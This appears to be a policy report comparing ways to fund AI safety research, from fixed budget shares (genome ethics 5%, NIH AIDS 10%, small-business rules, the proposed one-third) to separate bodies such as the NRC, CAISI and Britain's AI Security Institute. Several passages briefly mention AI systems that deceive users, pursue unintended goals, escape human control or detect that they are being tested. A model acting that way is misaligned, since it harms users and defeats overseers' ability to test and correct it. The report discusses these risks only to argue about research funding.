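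Under the law, the 5% rule doesn't apply in any year when the director certifies to one House and one Senate committee that too few proposals meet the requirements. This exception is sensible because it means the director never has to fund bad work to meet the target. A director who dislikes the programme could abuse it, but would have to do so in writing to Congress.

The programme produced a large academic literature on genetic privacy, testing and discrimination, and some of its work reached officials. In 1995 its working group helped to draft recommendations against health insurers' use of genetic information. A task force it convened reported on the safety of genetic tests in 1997, and the health secretary then set up an advisory committee on genetic testing. Congress banned genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment in 2008. The programme deserves some credit for that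 law, but patient groups and members of Congress had also spent years campaigning for it.

Critics thought this was a modest return. In 1992 a House committee complained that the programme had no dependable way to turn research into policy, and called for an independent body to do it. The 5% clause that Congress passed the next year requires the institute to review and fund proposals, but does not make anyone responsible for acting on the results. From 2000 the programme had a group of outside advisers, but according to the ELSI Research Advisors' *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005), their job was to advise the genome institute's council and help shape new research, so they too worked inside the research system.

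A fixed percentage for AI safety could fail in the same way. It might fund excellent papers on detecting deception in models while no company or regulator has to use the methods.

### Ten per cent for AIDS

In the early 1990s, when AIDS patients typically survived less than a year, NIH and Congress agreed to reserve about 10% of NIH's budget for AIDS research, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. The informal agreement lasted more than two decades, including the years from 1998 to 2003, when NIH's budget doubled. At exactly 10%, AIDS funding would have risen from about $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion over those years, whether or not the field had enough good projects to spend it on.

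Each NIH institute had to spend its AIDS allocation every year. To do so, some institutes stretched the definition of HIV research and others relaxed their quality standards, according to a news report on the website of KNUST, a university in Ghana. The report gives no figures for how much research was weak or mislabelled. But both problems are to be expected when an agency must spend a fixed sum by a deadline and has no exception like the genome institute's.

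The agreement came under pressure for other reasons too. Treatment had improved so much that people with HIV could expect an almost normal lifespan, NIH director Francis Collins wrote in *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* (2015). Critics asked why AIDS received more than heart disease, which does much more harm in the United States. When a member of Congress pressed Collins on this, he replied that NIH was ready to give up the 10%, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015). Congress had already omitted its usual instruction to maintain the share from the previous year's budget documents.

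NIH also narrowed its priorities for AIDS research. A working group sent Collins a report on how to get more from this research "in a Time of Budget Constraints", according to COSSA's *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report* (2014). Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research* lists the topics that NIH gave the highest priority for AIDS funding in August 2015, including vaccines and longer-acting treatments. NIH dropped the 10% share that December.

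The immediate change was small. NIH redirected $65 million, about 2% of its $3 billion AIDS budget, to work aimed more directly at ending the epidemic, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. Advocates were more worried about later years. In *Countering threats to AIDS research at NIH* (2016), the Treatment Action Group warned of damage to the basic science behind earlier treatments. Without the 10% set-aside, AIDS research was no longer guaranteed a share of new money when NIH's budget grew.

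### Small businesses

The small-business share, in place since 1982, has lasted longest. Agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must reserve 3.2% of it for small firms. Those that spend at least $1 billion must reserve another 0.45% for joint projects between small firms and research institutions. In 2022 the two programmes committed about $5.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

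Most agencies comply, but auditors have had trouble checking. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* found that nine of 11 agencies met the main requirement in 2014. The Agriculture Department should have been running the 0.45% programme but had never started it, partly because the guidance didn't explain when an agency had to run one. For 2015, eight of the nine agencies with usable data met the main requirement. GAO could not judge the other two, including the Defense Department, which has the largest research budget in the government.

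The base has also caused trouble. In 1998 some programme officials told auditors they weren't sure agencies were calculating it correctly, according to GAO's *Federal Research*. GAO also records that the Small Business Administration judged compliance by what agencies budgeted until 2016, and then by what they committed. The difference would matter for a safety percentage at NSF, which withheld some of its research money in 2026.

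Applying a fixed percentage only to research done outside government would also suit AI safety badly. It would exclude the federal centre that tests AI models, because the centre's staff work inside a government institute.

A firm's size is easier to check than a project's subject, but the check is not foolproof. Zhang reported that when Congress renewed the programme, Senator Joni Ernst complained that large companies had been crowding out "actual small businesses". From 2027, agencies must cap the number of proposals that one firm can submit.

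The SBIR and STTR programmes lost their legal authority on 30 September 2025, and their fixed percentages could not keep them running. Congress argued over reforms for six months, which froze billions of dollars, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). The new law keeps both percentages until 2031. It also lets agencies spend leftover 2026 money in 2027, as Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* explains, so firms that survived the wait may still receive some of that money. A fixed percentage for AI safety would run the same risk if it had an expiry date, and a small university group could lose its staff during a six-month lapse.

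### States that receive little research money

Congress once found that 28 states and territories together received only about 12% of NSF's research funding, according to the U.S. Code's *Experimental Program to Stimulate Competitive Research*. In 2022 it set rising minimum shares for such states and territories, with support from senators of both parties (Roll Call's *Underfunded states to get boost in high tech research money* (2022)). NSF comfortably exceeded those minimums in 2024, according to its *Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, and in 2025, according to its latest budget request.

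| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of research and education money | 16% | 16.5% |
| Actual share | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| Required share of scholarships and fellowships | 18% | 20% |
| Actual share | 18.6% | 36.8% |
| Success rate, universities in these states | 31% | 24% |
| Success rate, all universities | 27% | 20% |

If NSF missed the main target, it would only have to explain itself to Congress and submit a plan for complying the next year. The fellowship target applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the text on OMB.report. Good compliance under such weak rules suggests either that reporting to Congress is enough to motivate an agency or that the targets were easy to meet.

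There is some evidence that the targets were easy to meet. The share NSF reached in 2024 was already well above the 2025 requirement. NSF also has a dedicated programme for these states, which spent $251 million in 2025. Without that money, their share would have been just under 17%, barely enough to meet the target through ordinary competitions. In 2024 they would have missed it slightly.

The share also depends on which states are eligible. A state traditionally qualified if it received no more than 0.75% of NSF's money, but Congress has suspended removals from the list through 2027. Alabama now averages 0.96% and is still eligible. Excluding it would lower the 2025 share from 20.5% to about 19.0%. Keeping it on the list makes the target easier to meet without sending more money to states such as Wyoming.

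Part of the dedicated programme helps pay for proposals from these states that reviewers have already recommended but that NSF's ordinary programmes cannot afford. In 2025 NSF supported 120 awards this way. The prior recommendation should keep weaker proposals from receiving these awards, a concern that the states' higher success rate might raise. An AI agency could similarly use safety money to fund the best safety proposals that just missed out in general AI competitions.

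The five states that joined in 1980 have on average doubled their share of NSF money, while places that joined since 2000 have gained only 8%. Some of these states would presumably have built stronger universities anyway.

The small-business and low-funded-state rules have a political advantage that AI safety lacks, because their beneficiaries are in particular places and have senators to represent them. It's also fairly easy to check whether a university is in Maine, whereas competent reviewers can disagree about whether a project is safety research.

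### The proposal to reserve a third for safety

In October 2023, 24 AI experts, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a much larger percentage, asking major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use (TIME). Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue for that figure in several steps in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

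The authors argue that being unprepared for advanced AI would be far worse than preparing too early. Companies are racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and it may arrive within this decade or the next. Such systems could pursue goals that nobody intended, and people could lose control of them permanently.

They then argue that more computing power will not solve the problem. Some aspects of robustness improve as models grow, but others stay the same or get worse, and larger models are harder to interpret. Finally, they argue that more research may well make progress because few people have tried. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They conclude that funders should spend at least a third, an amount "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

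The premise that AI would advance quickly has held up well. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems had limited autonomy. By July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described a sharp increase in the use of autonomous agents. The premise that safety research is neglected fits some public funders less well. It is based on publication counts, and NSF's computing directorate was already spending 10–15% of its AI money on trustworthy AI in the broad sense.

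Even if all the premises are true, they support spending much more on safety than now, but not one third in particular. A funder who wanted to derive a percentage would compare what the next dollar achieves in safety with what it achieves elsewhere, and the right share might turn out to be 10% or 60%. Bengio and colleagues make no such estimate. Their comparison with capabilities doesn't justify one third either, because a third for safety would match capabilities spending only if the remaining third went to something else, such as using existing AI in medicine. The figure is best read as an informed judgement about the scale of the effort.

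It would be a very large change for most of the budgets in question:

| AI funding | Total | Counted as safety now | One third |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, a typical year in 2018–2022 | $800m | $20m in dedicated programmes, or $80–120m broadly defined | $267m |
| Britain's 2025 plan, four years | £1,824m | £240m | £608m |
| Canada's 2026 strategy, five years | C$2,300m | C$50m | C$767m |

Whether a funding package meets a fixed percentage depends largely on which research counts. The list of qualifying research includes reducing bias and defending against biological and cyber attacks that use AI. Under that definition, Britain's October 2026 package might already meet the percentage because it includes biosecurity and cyber programmes, though less than 20% of it was for safety in the narrow sense.

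An agency also could not meet a one-third target immediately. In the earlier model of the NIH doubling, the agency has only 45 of its budget of 200 left for new grants when growth stops. Even if it gave all 45 to safety, it would miss the target of 67 that year. If the rule applied only to new grants, safety would reach a third of total spending after four years, and other AI researchers would keep two-thirds of the new money throughout.

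### Are there enough good projects?

Raising NSF's dedicated safety funding from $20 million to $267 million would pay for nearly 1,000 more full-time researchers at $250,000 each, well over the total of about 600 in the technical safety field in 2025. An immediate one-third rule under the narrow definition would therefore almost certainly fund some poor work.

Supporters can reply that there are plenty of problems to study. The Singapore document lists priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, from tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested to ways of removing dangerous knowledge from openly released models. Bengio and several of his co-authors helped to write the document, so it is not independent support for the one-third proposal. A list of problems also doesn't show that there are enough good proposals to fund. The document notes that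 existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. More research money would also do little to get companies to adopt standards and safeguards, which the document identifies as the main obstacle in protecting children from AI-generated abuse.

The shortage is a good reason to phase in a percentage and to copy the genome law's exception. It is a weaker reason to reject a percentage altogether, because steady funding helps attract people to a field.

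### Would agencies relabel their way to the target?

Some agencies would relabel other research as safety work to meet a fixed percentage. NIH institutes stretched the definition of AIDS research to spend 10% on it, and auditors found doubtful projects counted in the nanotechnology programme's safety share even though it had no quota. An agency that spends 12% on trustworthy AI and must reach 33% would have a much stronger motive to relabel.

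Relabelling wastes part of the increase, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose NSF starts with $100 million of trustworthy AI research and has to reach $267 million. If half of the additional $167 million were relabelled, real safety research would still grow by more than 80%. But the public figures would overstate the growth, and Congress might not realize that the problem was only half solved.

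Outside checks would help limit relabelling. An agency could publish every project it counts toward the required share and pay independent reviewers to classify a sample, and the law could require the agency to subtract any projects they reject from the reported total. None of the four older rules includes such a check, so it is hard to know how much relabelling it would prevent.

### When safety work also makes AI more capable

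A method that makes a language model follow instructions more reliably could make the model safer, but it would also make it a better product. The Federation of American Scientists ran into the same problem when it sorted NSF's grants. One of its examples is a project that improves a model's test scores and also makes the model easier to interpret. The Federation counts this mainly as capabilities research, but another reader could reasonably count it mainly as safety research.

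The ambiguity does more harm when the percentage is fixed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, with 5% going to safety in the baseline. Gan compares constant shares chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works with the best constant shares chosen once this is known. Choosing early makes the result only slightly worse, unless safety work also advances capability. In that case, learning how much it does so changes which divisions are feasible.

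This mildly supports setting a percentage despite uncertainty about what safety research will achieve, but it comes from simulations of a company's computing, and a grant agency differs from a company in many ways. Gan also finds that safety work that uses computing taken from customers should mostly come early, because earlier knowledge reduces danger for longer. A percentage that starts high and declines could therefore do better than a constant one, though a high start is hard to reconcile with the need to phase in public funding.

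Agencies can reduce the problem by asking what a project would achieve if it had no effect on performance. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call had such a rule. But a strict test would also reject some useful work, because companies are most likely to adopt methods that improve both safety and performance.

### Does public money matter next to company spending?

Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. US agencies requested $3.3 billion for AI research the following year, and a third of that would be $1.1 billion, or about 1% of the private figure. The comparison exaggerates the gap because investment includes far more than research, but companies do spend much more. A sceptic might conclude that governments should leave safety research to the companies that profit from AI.

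The call from Bengio and colleagues covers companies too. Some have made similar pledges, but these are voluntary and last only as long as managers choose to keep them. In 2023, as Gan notes, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. It disbanded the team responsible within a year.

Companies also leave gaps in safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted nine company papers on safety evaluations, three on honest AI, two on making systems safe by design, and none on risks from several AI systems interacting. It suggests that outside funders should back different approaches so the field does not depend on the companies' choices. Companies may have done unpublished work on these subjects, and their priorities may have changed since 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation,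 an advocacy group, argues that the lack of reliable ways to check AI systems is a market failure that philanthropy is too small to fix.

These are good reasons for governments to fund safety research, but they don't require the same percentage everywhere. They are also reasons to spend public money on subjects that companies neglect. If a government spent its whole third on evaluations companies would have paid for anyway, it would meet the target but add little safety research.

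### Asking every AI project to address safety

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a different approach for NSF. Every application for an AI grant could include a statement on how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and reviewers could favour projects that offer some benefit. NSF could also encourage or require grantees to follow the federal guidelines on managing AI risks.

Like UKRI's rules on responsible AI, this requirement would reach researchers outside safety programmes. A medical team, for example, might test its model on images from an unfamiliar scanner because reviewers would ask about such tests. Nobody would need to decide whether the whole grant counted as safety research, and if AI funding surged, the requirement would automatically cover the new money.

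Applicants can write a paragraph about trustworthiness without changing their research. Such a statement would have some effect if reviewers scored it and grantees had to report what they did. Even then, it would mostly improve robustness and fairness in ordinary projects. A medical team is unlikely to find out whether language models deceive their users, so narrow safety research would still need its own funding.

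As well as the statement, the federation wanted NSF to expand its dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes until they made up "a significant fraction of its overall AI budget", but it didn't name a percentage.

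## Separate safety bodies with their own budgets

A fixed percentage leaves safety money with the agency that promotes the technology, and that agency's managers still choose the projects. A government can instead fund a separate organisation whose main job is safety. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974, after a single agency responsible for both promotion and safety had neglected research on reactor accidents. Britain and the United States have since set up small public bodies that test AI models, but these bodies answer to politicians who want their countries' AI industries to grow.

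### How breeder reactors crowded out safety research

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its reactors. The commission kept its licensing staff apart from its development staff but put safety research on the development side. Licensing engineers who wanted an experiment had to ask the division that developed reactors to pay for it.

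Milton Shaw ran that division from the mid-1960s. His priority was the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. He considered ordinary water-cooled reactors a mature technology that manufacturers could finish on their own. In the early 1970s the AEC spent roughly $40 million a year on reactor safety research and well over $100 million on the breeder. Shaw's division also moved some safety money at the national laboratories to breeder work.

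Companies were meanwhile ordering water-cooled reactors several times larger than any then running. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of full power. In a large plant that is around 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if a big pipe bursts and the cooling water escapes. Engineers could no longer assume that the building around a large reactor would contain a melted core, so safety depended on emergency pumps refilling the core in time.

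In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested this idea on a small model with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Steam swept most of the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it reached the core. The model was too small and simple to prove that a real system would fail. But the AEC had no large test to compare with it, because the Idaho reactor it had planned in the early 1960s for that purpose was years behind schedule.

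The AEC issued interim cooling rules in June 1971, and critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged them. Hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. Engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules, and some described safety projects that Shaw's division had cut or delayed. The final rules made only a modest change, lowering the maximum allowed temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, but the hearings seriously damaged the AEC's credibility.

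In 1973, before Congress acted, commission chair Dixy Lee Ray took safety research away from Shaw and gave it to a new division inside the AEC, and Shaw resigned. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and moved its development work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The act also gave the NRC an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, so the people who licensed reactors could pay for their own experiments.

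### What happened to the nuclear safety money

The figures below are approximate. The last column adjusts them for consumer prices.

| Period | Agency | Safety research, $ million a year | In 1971 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | AEC | about 40 | 40 |
| Late 1970s | NRC | over 100 | about 67 |
| Early 1980s | NRC | over 200 | about 90 |
| Late 1990s | NRC | about 50 | about 12 |

Funding for safety research more than doubled in real terms within about ten years, then fell far below its level under the AEC. Only large errors in the figures would change this pattern.

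The separation was not the only cause of the rise. After the hearings, Congress would probably have wanted more safety research even if the AEC had survived. The budget peaked soon after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when part of a reactor core melted. Breeder spending also grew severalfold during the 1970s, so safety research received much more money but not clearly a larger share of reactor research spending.

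The decline happened because American utilities stopped ordering reactors, the large experiments ended, and the Reagan administration cut civilian spending. From 1991 Congress also made the NRC recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, which gave those companies a direct reason to oppose research they considered unnecessary. The research office had a basis in law throughout, but the law set no minimum for its budget.

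The independent research benefited both the industry and the public by showing that the emergency systems worked better than critics had feared. The delayed Idaho reactor ran its first nuclear test of a burst pipe in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. In 1988, after many more experiments, the NRC let companies use more realistic calculations.

Despite its independence, the office had concentrated on large burst pipes, the subject of the hearings. The accident at Three Mile Island began instead with a small leak through a stuck valve. A safety body for AI could make a similar mistake if it spent most of its money on the danger that had led politicians to create it.

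### An American institute with three names

The Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to MeriTalk. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards and has little regulatory power. Congress provided the institute's first $10 million for 2024, and the institute received the same amount in each of the next two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

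For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million of that for the institute, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could have given the institute $4 million and still followed the instruction, provided it spent the rest on other AI work.

The institute came close to losing people when the Trump administration took office. Staff expected dismissals in February 2025, although Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that NIST's technical employees might be spared. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name reflected a move away from safety and towards rapid growth of the technology, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan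 AI innovation bill* (2026). By October 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The administration's 2027 request would greatly increase CAISI's budget, to $27 million, and pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, according to the House Science Committee hearing document *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

| NIST, $ million | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
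|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 10 | 27 | +17 |
| Other AI measurement and standards | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Quantum technology | 90 | 62 | −28 |
| Biotechnology | 57 | 38 | −19 |
| All of NIST | 1,847 | 854 | −993 |

CAISI would get the whole increase for AI, and its share of NIST's AI money would rise from 18% to 37%. Quantum technology and biotechnology would lose $47 million between them, so this is a reallocation. NIST's total budget would fall by 54%, partly because $663 million of the 2026 budget paid for one-off projects that members of Congress had requested. Without those projects, the cut is 28%.

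About $11 million of the increase is for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their vulnerabilities and the threats they pose to national security. That is safety research in the narrow sense, although measuring how well a model performs also helps its developer. Another $5 million is for publishing evaluations and promoting advanced AI that "protects free speech and American values". If CAISI spent that $5 million on tests of political slant, about $22 million of its $27 million would be for safety in the narrow sense, which is more than twice its present budget.

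The request describes the purpose of the whole increase in commercial terms, including "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". This puts CAISI's managers in a position similar to the AEC's. Finding a serious flaw in an American model serves the aim of evaluation but could harm the commercial aim.

### What Congress has proposed for CAISI

The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop noted in June 2026. A commerce secretary can therefore rename it or change its priorities without asking Congress.

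A bill to change this, the AI Security and Innovation Act, passed the House science committee unanimously that month. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

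| Proposal | Money for CAISI | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Administration's request | $27 million in 2027 | Sent to Congress in April 2026 |
| House spending bill | No sum in the bill's NIST paragraphs | Approved by committee in May 2026 |
| Senate spending bill | No sum in the committee's summary | Committee draft in November 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved by committee in June 2026 |
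| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Discussion draft in June 2026 |

The lower authorisation is less than the administration requested. Congress may still appropriate a different amount, but opponents of the increase could cite the $20 million as the figure Congress had agreed to.

If CAISI's budget stayed at $20 million, its share of AI funding would shrink whenever AI budgets grew, the same problem Britain's safety institute faces. CAISI's $10 million in 2026 equals about 0.36% of the administration's request for federal AI research that year.

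The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a much broader bill on advanced AI that includes the centre. It offers more money but would override many state AI laws, which makes it harder to pass. Axios reports that a bipartisan Senate bill would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards and tests with industry.

None of these bills appropriates money. Funding depends on the annual spending bills, which treat CAISI as a small part of NIST. The House Appropriations Committee has approved the House version (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*). That bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), provides $1 billion for NIST's research account. About $275 million of this is for local projects chosen by members of Congress, which leaves $725 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and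 Related Agencies Summary*).

The administration requested $729 million for the same account and included no such projects. The House amount is therefore almost exactly what NIST would need to carry out its plan, including the $27 million for CAISI. But if the House also wanted to protect quantum technology or biotechnology from the proposed cuts, NIST would have to take the money from elsewhere in the account.

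The Senate's position is less clear. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole. The committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), dated 12 November, was still a draft open to amendment. Agencies were operating under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws normally continue the previous year's funding, so each extension delays the increase for CAISI, even though both parties seem to support it.

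### The White House moves closer

Control of CAISI became a more pressing issue in autumn 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official mentioned coordination problems.

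CAISI officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to a November story by the Associated Press (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

There are good reasons for the White House to be involved. Tests of whether a model can help somebody attack a power grid or make a weapon draw on secret information from several departments, and a small office at NIST has little authority over any of them. Companies may also respond faster to the president's staff. But Kratsios is responsible for promoting American AI, including the Genesis Mission, and under this arrangement he also helps manage the people who test it. Congress ended a similar overlap between promotion and safety oversight for nuclear reactors in 1974.

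The halt in publication matters more for research than for security. If CAISI tests a model privately, officials may learn that it is dangerous, but university researchers cannot check the method or improve it. The halt is also hard to reconcile with the administration's request for $5 million partly to publish evaluations. Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, developed with CAISI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept the outputs of AI on "institutional faith", but when government tests are unpublished, people have to trust the results in a similar way.

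### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

The British government began on a larger scale, announcing £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. Two months later it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce, which recruited researchers from AI companies and universities and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the permanent AI Safety Institute.

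Britain's AI Security Institute grew to more than 100 technical specialists by 2025. Its planned budget is £60 million a year (roughly $80 million), about eight times CAISI's, and it received another £120 million in October 2026. Even the $27 million requested for CAISI would be a third of the British institute's planned annual budget before that addition.

In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as people using AI to help make weapons, carry out cyber attacks or commit crimes, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry.

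The change was a retreat from safety under the broad definition, which includes fairness as part of trustworthy AI. It made little difference or even helped under the narrow definition, which had never counted work on bias. The institute launched the Alignment Project, its main grant competition for alignment research, five months after the change of name. The American renaming went further, because the administration added commercial success to CAISI's purposes.

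### How the three bodies compare

| | NRC research office | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 1974 law | Executive decision | Created by ministers as part of a ministry |
| Budget | Part of the regulator's annual budget | Up to $10 million within NIST's research account in 2026 | £60 million a year planned for four years, plus £120 million |
| Parent body also promotes the technology? | No | Yes | Yes |
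| Access to what it studies | Companies must supply data to get a licence | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The biggest difference is in access. A company had to explain its emergency cooling system to the NRC to get a licence to run its reactor, whereas an AI company can release a model even if it refuses to let CAISI test it. The White House finished a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but it is voluntary and officials had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

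Voluntary access can work. In June 2023 the British prime minister announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Progress was slow at first, but by the end of 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies benefit from free expert testing. They would have less reason to cooperate if the institutes began to publish damaging results, which makes it harder for institutes that rely on voluntary access to publish everything they find.

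Pay is a problem for both AI bodies. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector and that the government should recruit them for short "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Ordinary US government salaries are capped at just under $200,000. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, or around $190,000, which is very high for the civil service but no higher than the American cap. So Britain's advantage probably comes more from having enough money for many posts and computing than from individual salaries. People who want to work on safety are more likely to accept lower pay if they have capable colleagues and models to test.

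Tours of duty also have a drawback, because a researcher who expects to return to an AI company in two years may hesitate to publish a harsh assessment of it. Many of the nuclear regulator's engineers could also work for utilities, which created a similar risk, but the regulator could offer them a career.

### Does separation protect the money or the mission?

Separation protected the mission of nuclear safety research better than its budget. The NRC's research office still exists and has not become a programme for promoting reactors. Five commissioners with fixed terms run the NRC, and no more than three may belong to one party, so a new president cannot quickly replace them all. But the research budget still lost most of its value after the early 1980s.

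CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million after a change of president and may now nearly triple, but its mission changed within months. The new mission may explain the larger budget request, because an administration that disliked "AI safety" found it easier to support tests of foreign models and of threats to national security. Supporters of safety research could reasonably accept this change if the centre keeps testing American models just as carefully, but with no published research, outsiders can't tell whether it does.

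Britain's institute has done best on both counts, though it has no more legal protection than CAISI. Its multi-year budget helps, since ministers do not have to make a new case for it every year, and governments of both main parties have supported it. That support could disappear after an election or a financial crisis. In late 2024 the technology secretary said he wanted to establish the institute in law, which would make it harder to close but would not by itself guarantee its budget.

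For the United States, a law would be worth having even at $20 million a year. It would set the centre's duties, and the commerce secretary would need Congress's approval to drop any of them. The bill could do more to make the centre independent. It allows but does not require the secretary to study whether the centre should become an agency within the Commerce Department and to recommend how much money it needs (House Science Committee (2026)). Such an agency would still report to the secretary, who is responsible for helping American companies sell more. A body with fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to publish its methods would be closer to what Congress created in 1974.

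### The objection that ordinary grants stay the same

Separate safety bodies leave the main AI research agencies unchanged. If CAISI's budget rose to $27 million, NSF would still fund the same robotics and computer vision projects. A large part of AI research would give safety no more attention than before, and its managers might give safety less attention because another organization was now responsible for it.

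The nuclear case supports this objection. The NRC's research office could check whether existing designs were safe, but Congress did not want it to develop reactors. The energy agency could develop safer designs but was more interested in the breeder reactor. Neither agency strongly supported research on making ordinary reactors safer. Congress responded in 1977 by telling the NRC to draw up a plan for research on improved safety systems. AI has the same division. A testing body may discover that a model deceives its users, but the researchers and companies that build models have to train one that does not.

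But a separate body can influence other research if others need its results. The NRC's experiments led to computer programs for simulating accidents, and companies' own calculations had to meet NRC standards, so the NRC affected safety spending across the industry despite its modest budget. CAISI and the British institute can publish tests that university groups use, and the British institute also awards grants. CAISI's silence is especially damaging because neither institute has power over companies, so their influence depends on how good and how public their work is.

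The objection is a reason to fund safety research through both separate bodies and ordinary grants. Few university groups could evaluate the most capable models with an ordinary grant, but NSF grants are better suited than separate bodies to training students and trying many ideas about alignment. NSF's short-lived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme shows that the agency can run a safety competition.

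Governments that fund safety research through both a grant agency and a separate institute should count the two together. If a country moved $20 million of safety research from its grant agency to a new institute, the institute's budget would look like a gain while total safety spending stayed the same. As far as their budgets show, the British and American bodies were not set up with money moved in this way, but a finance ministry short of money could easily cut a university safety programme because an institute now does that work.

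## Which budget instructions an agency must obey

American agencies must obey Congress's spending instructions when they are written in a law, but may legally ignore those that appear only in a committee report. Where a safety set-aside is written can therefore matter more than its size, because an agency can spend even a large sum on something else if only a committee report reserves it for safety.

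| Where the instruction is | Example | Must the agency obey? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an appropriation | At least $118.8 million for Antarctic logistics | Yes | Until the money expires |
| Percentage in a standing law | 5% of the genome institute's main budget for ethics research | Yes, apart from exceptions in the law | Until Congress changes it |
| Table that an appropriation makes binding | Minimum sums for NSF's education programmes | Yes | Until the money expires |
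| Report language | No NSF directorate to lose more than 5% | No | Usually a year |
| Agency's own plan | NSF's division of research money among directorates | No, but some changes require notice | Until the agency revises it |

The clearest instruction is a sum written into the text of an appropriation, because the same law supplies the money and states its purpose. A standing percentage requirement applies every year, but Congress can override it in a later appropriation.

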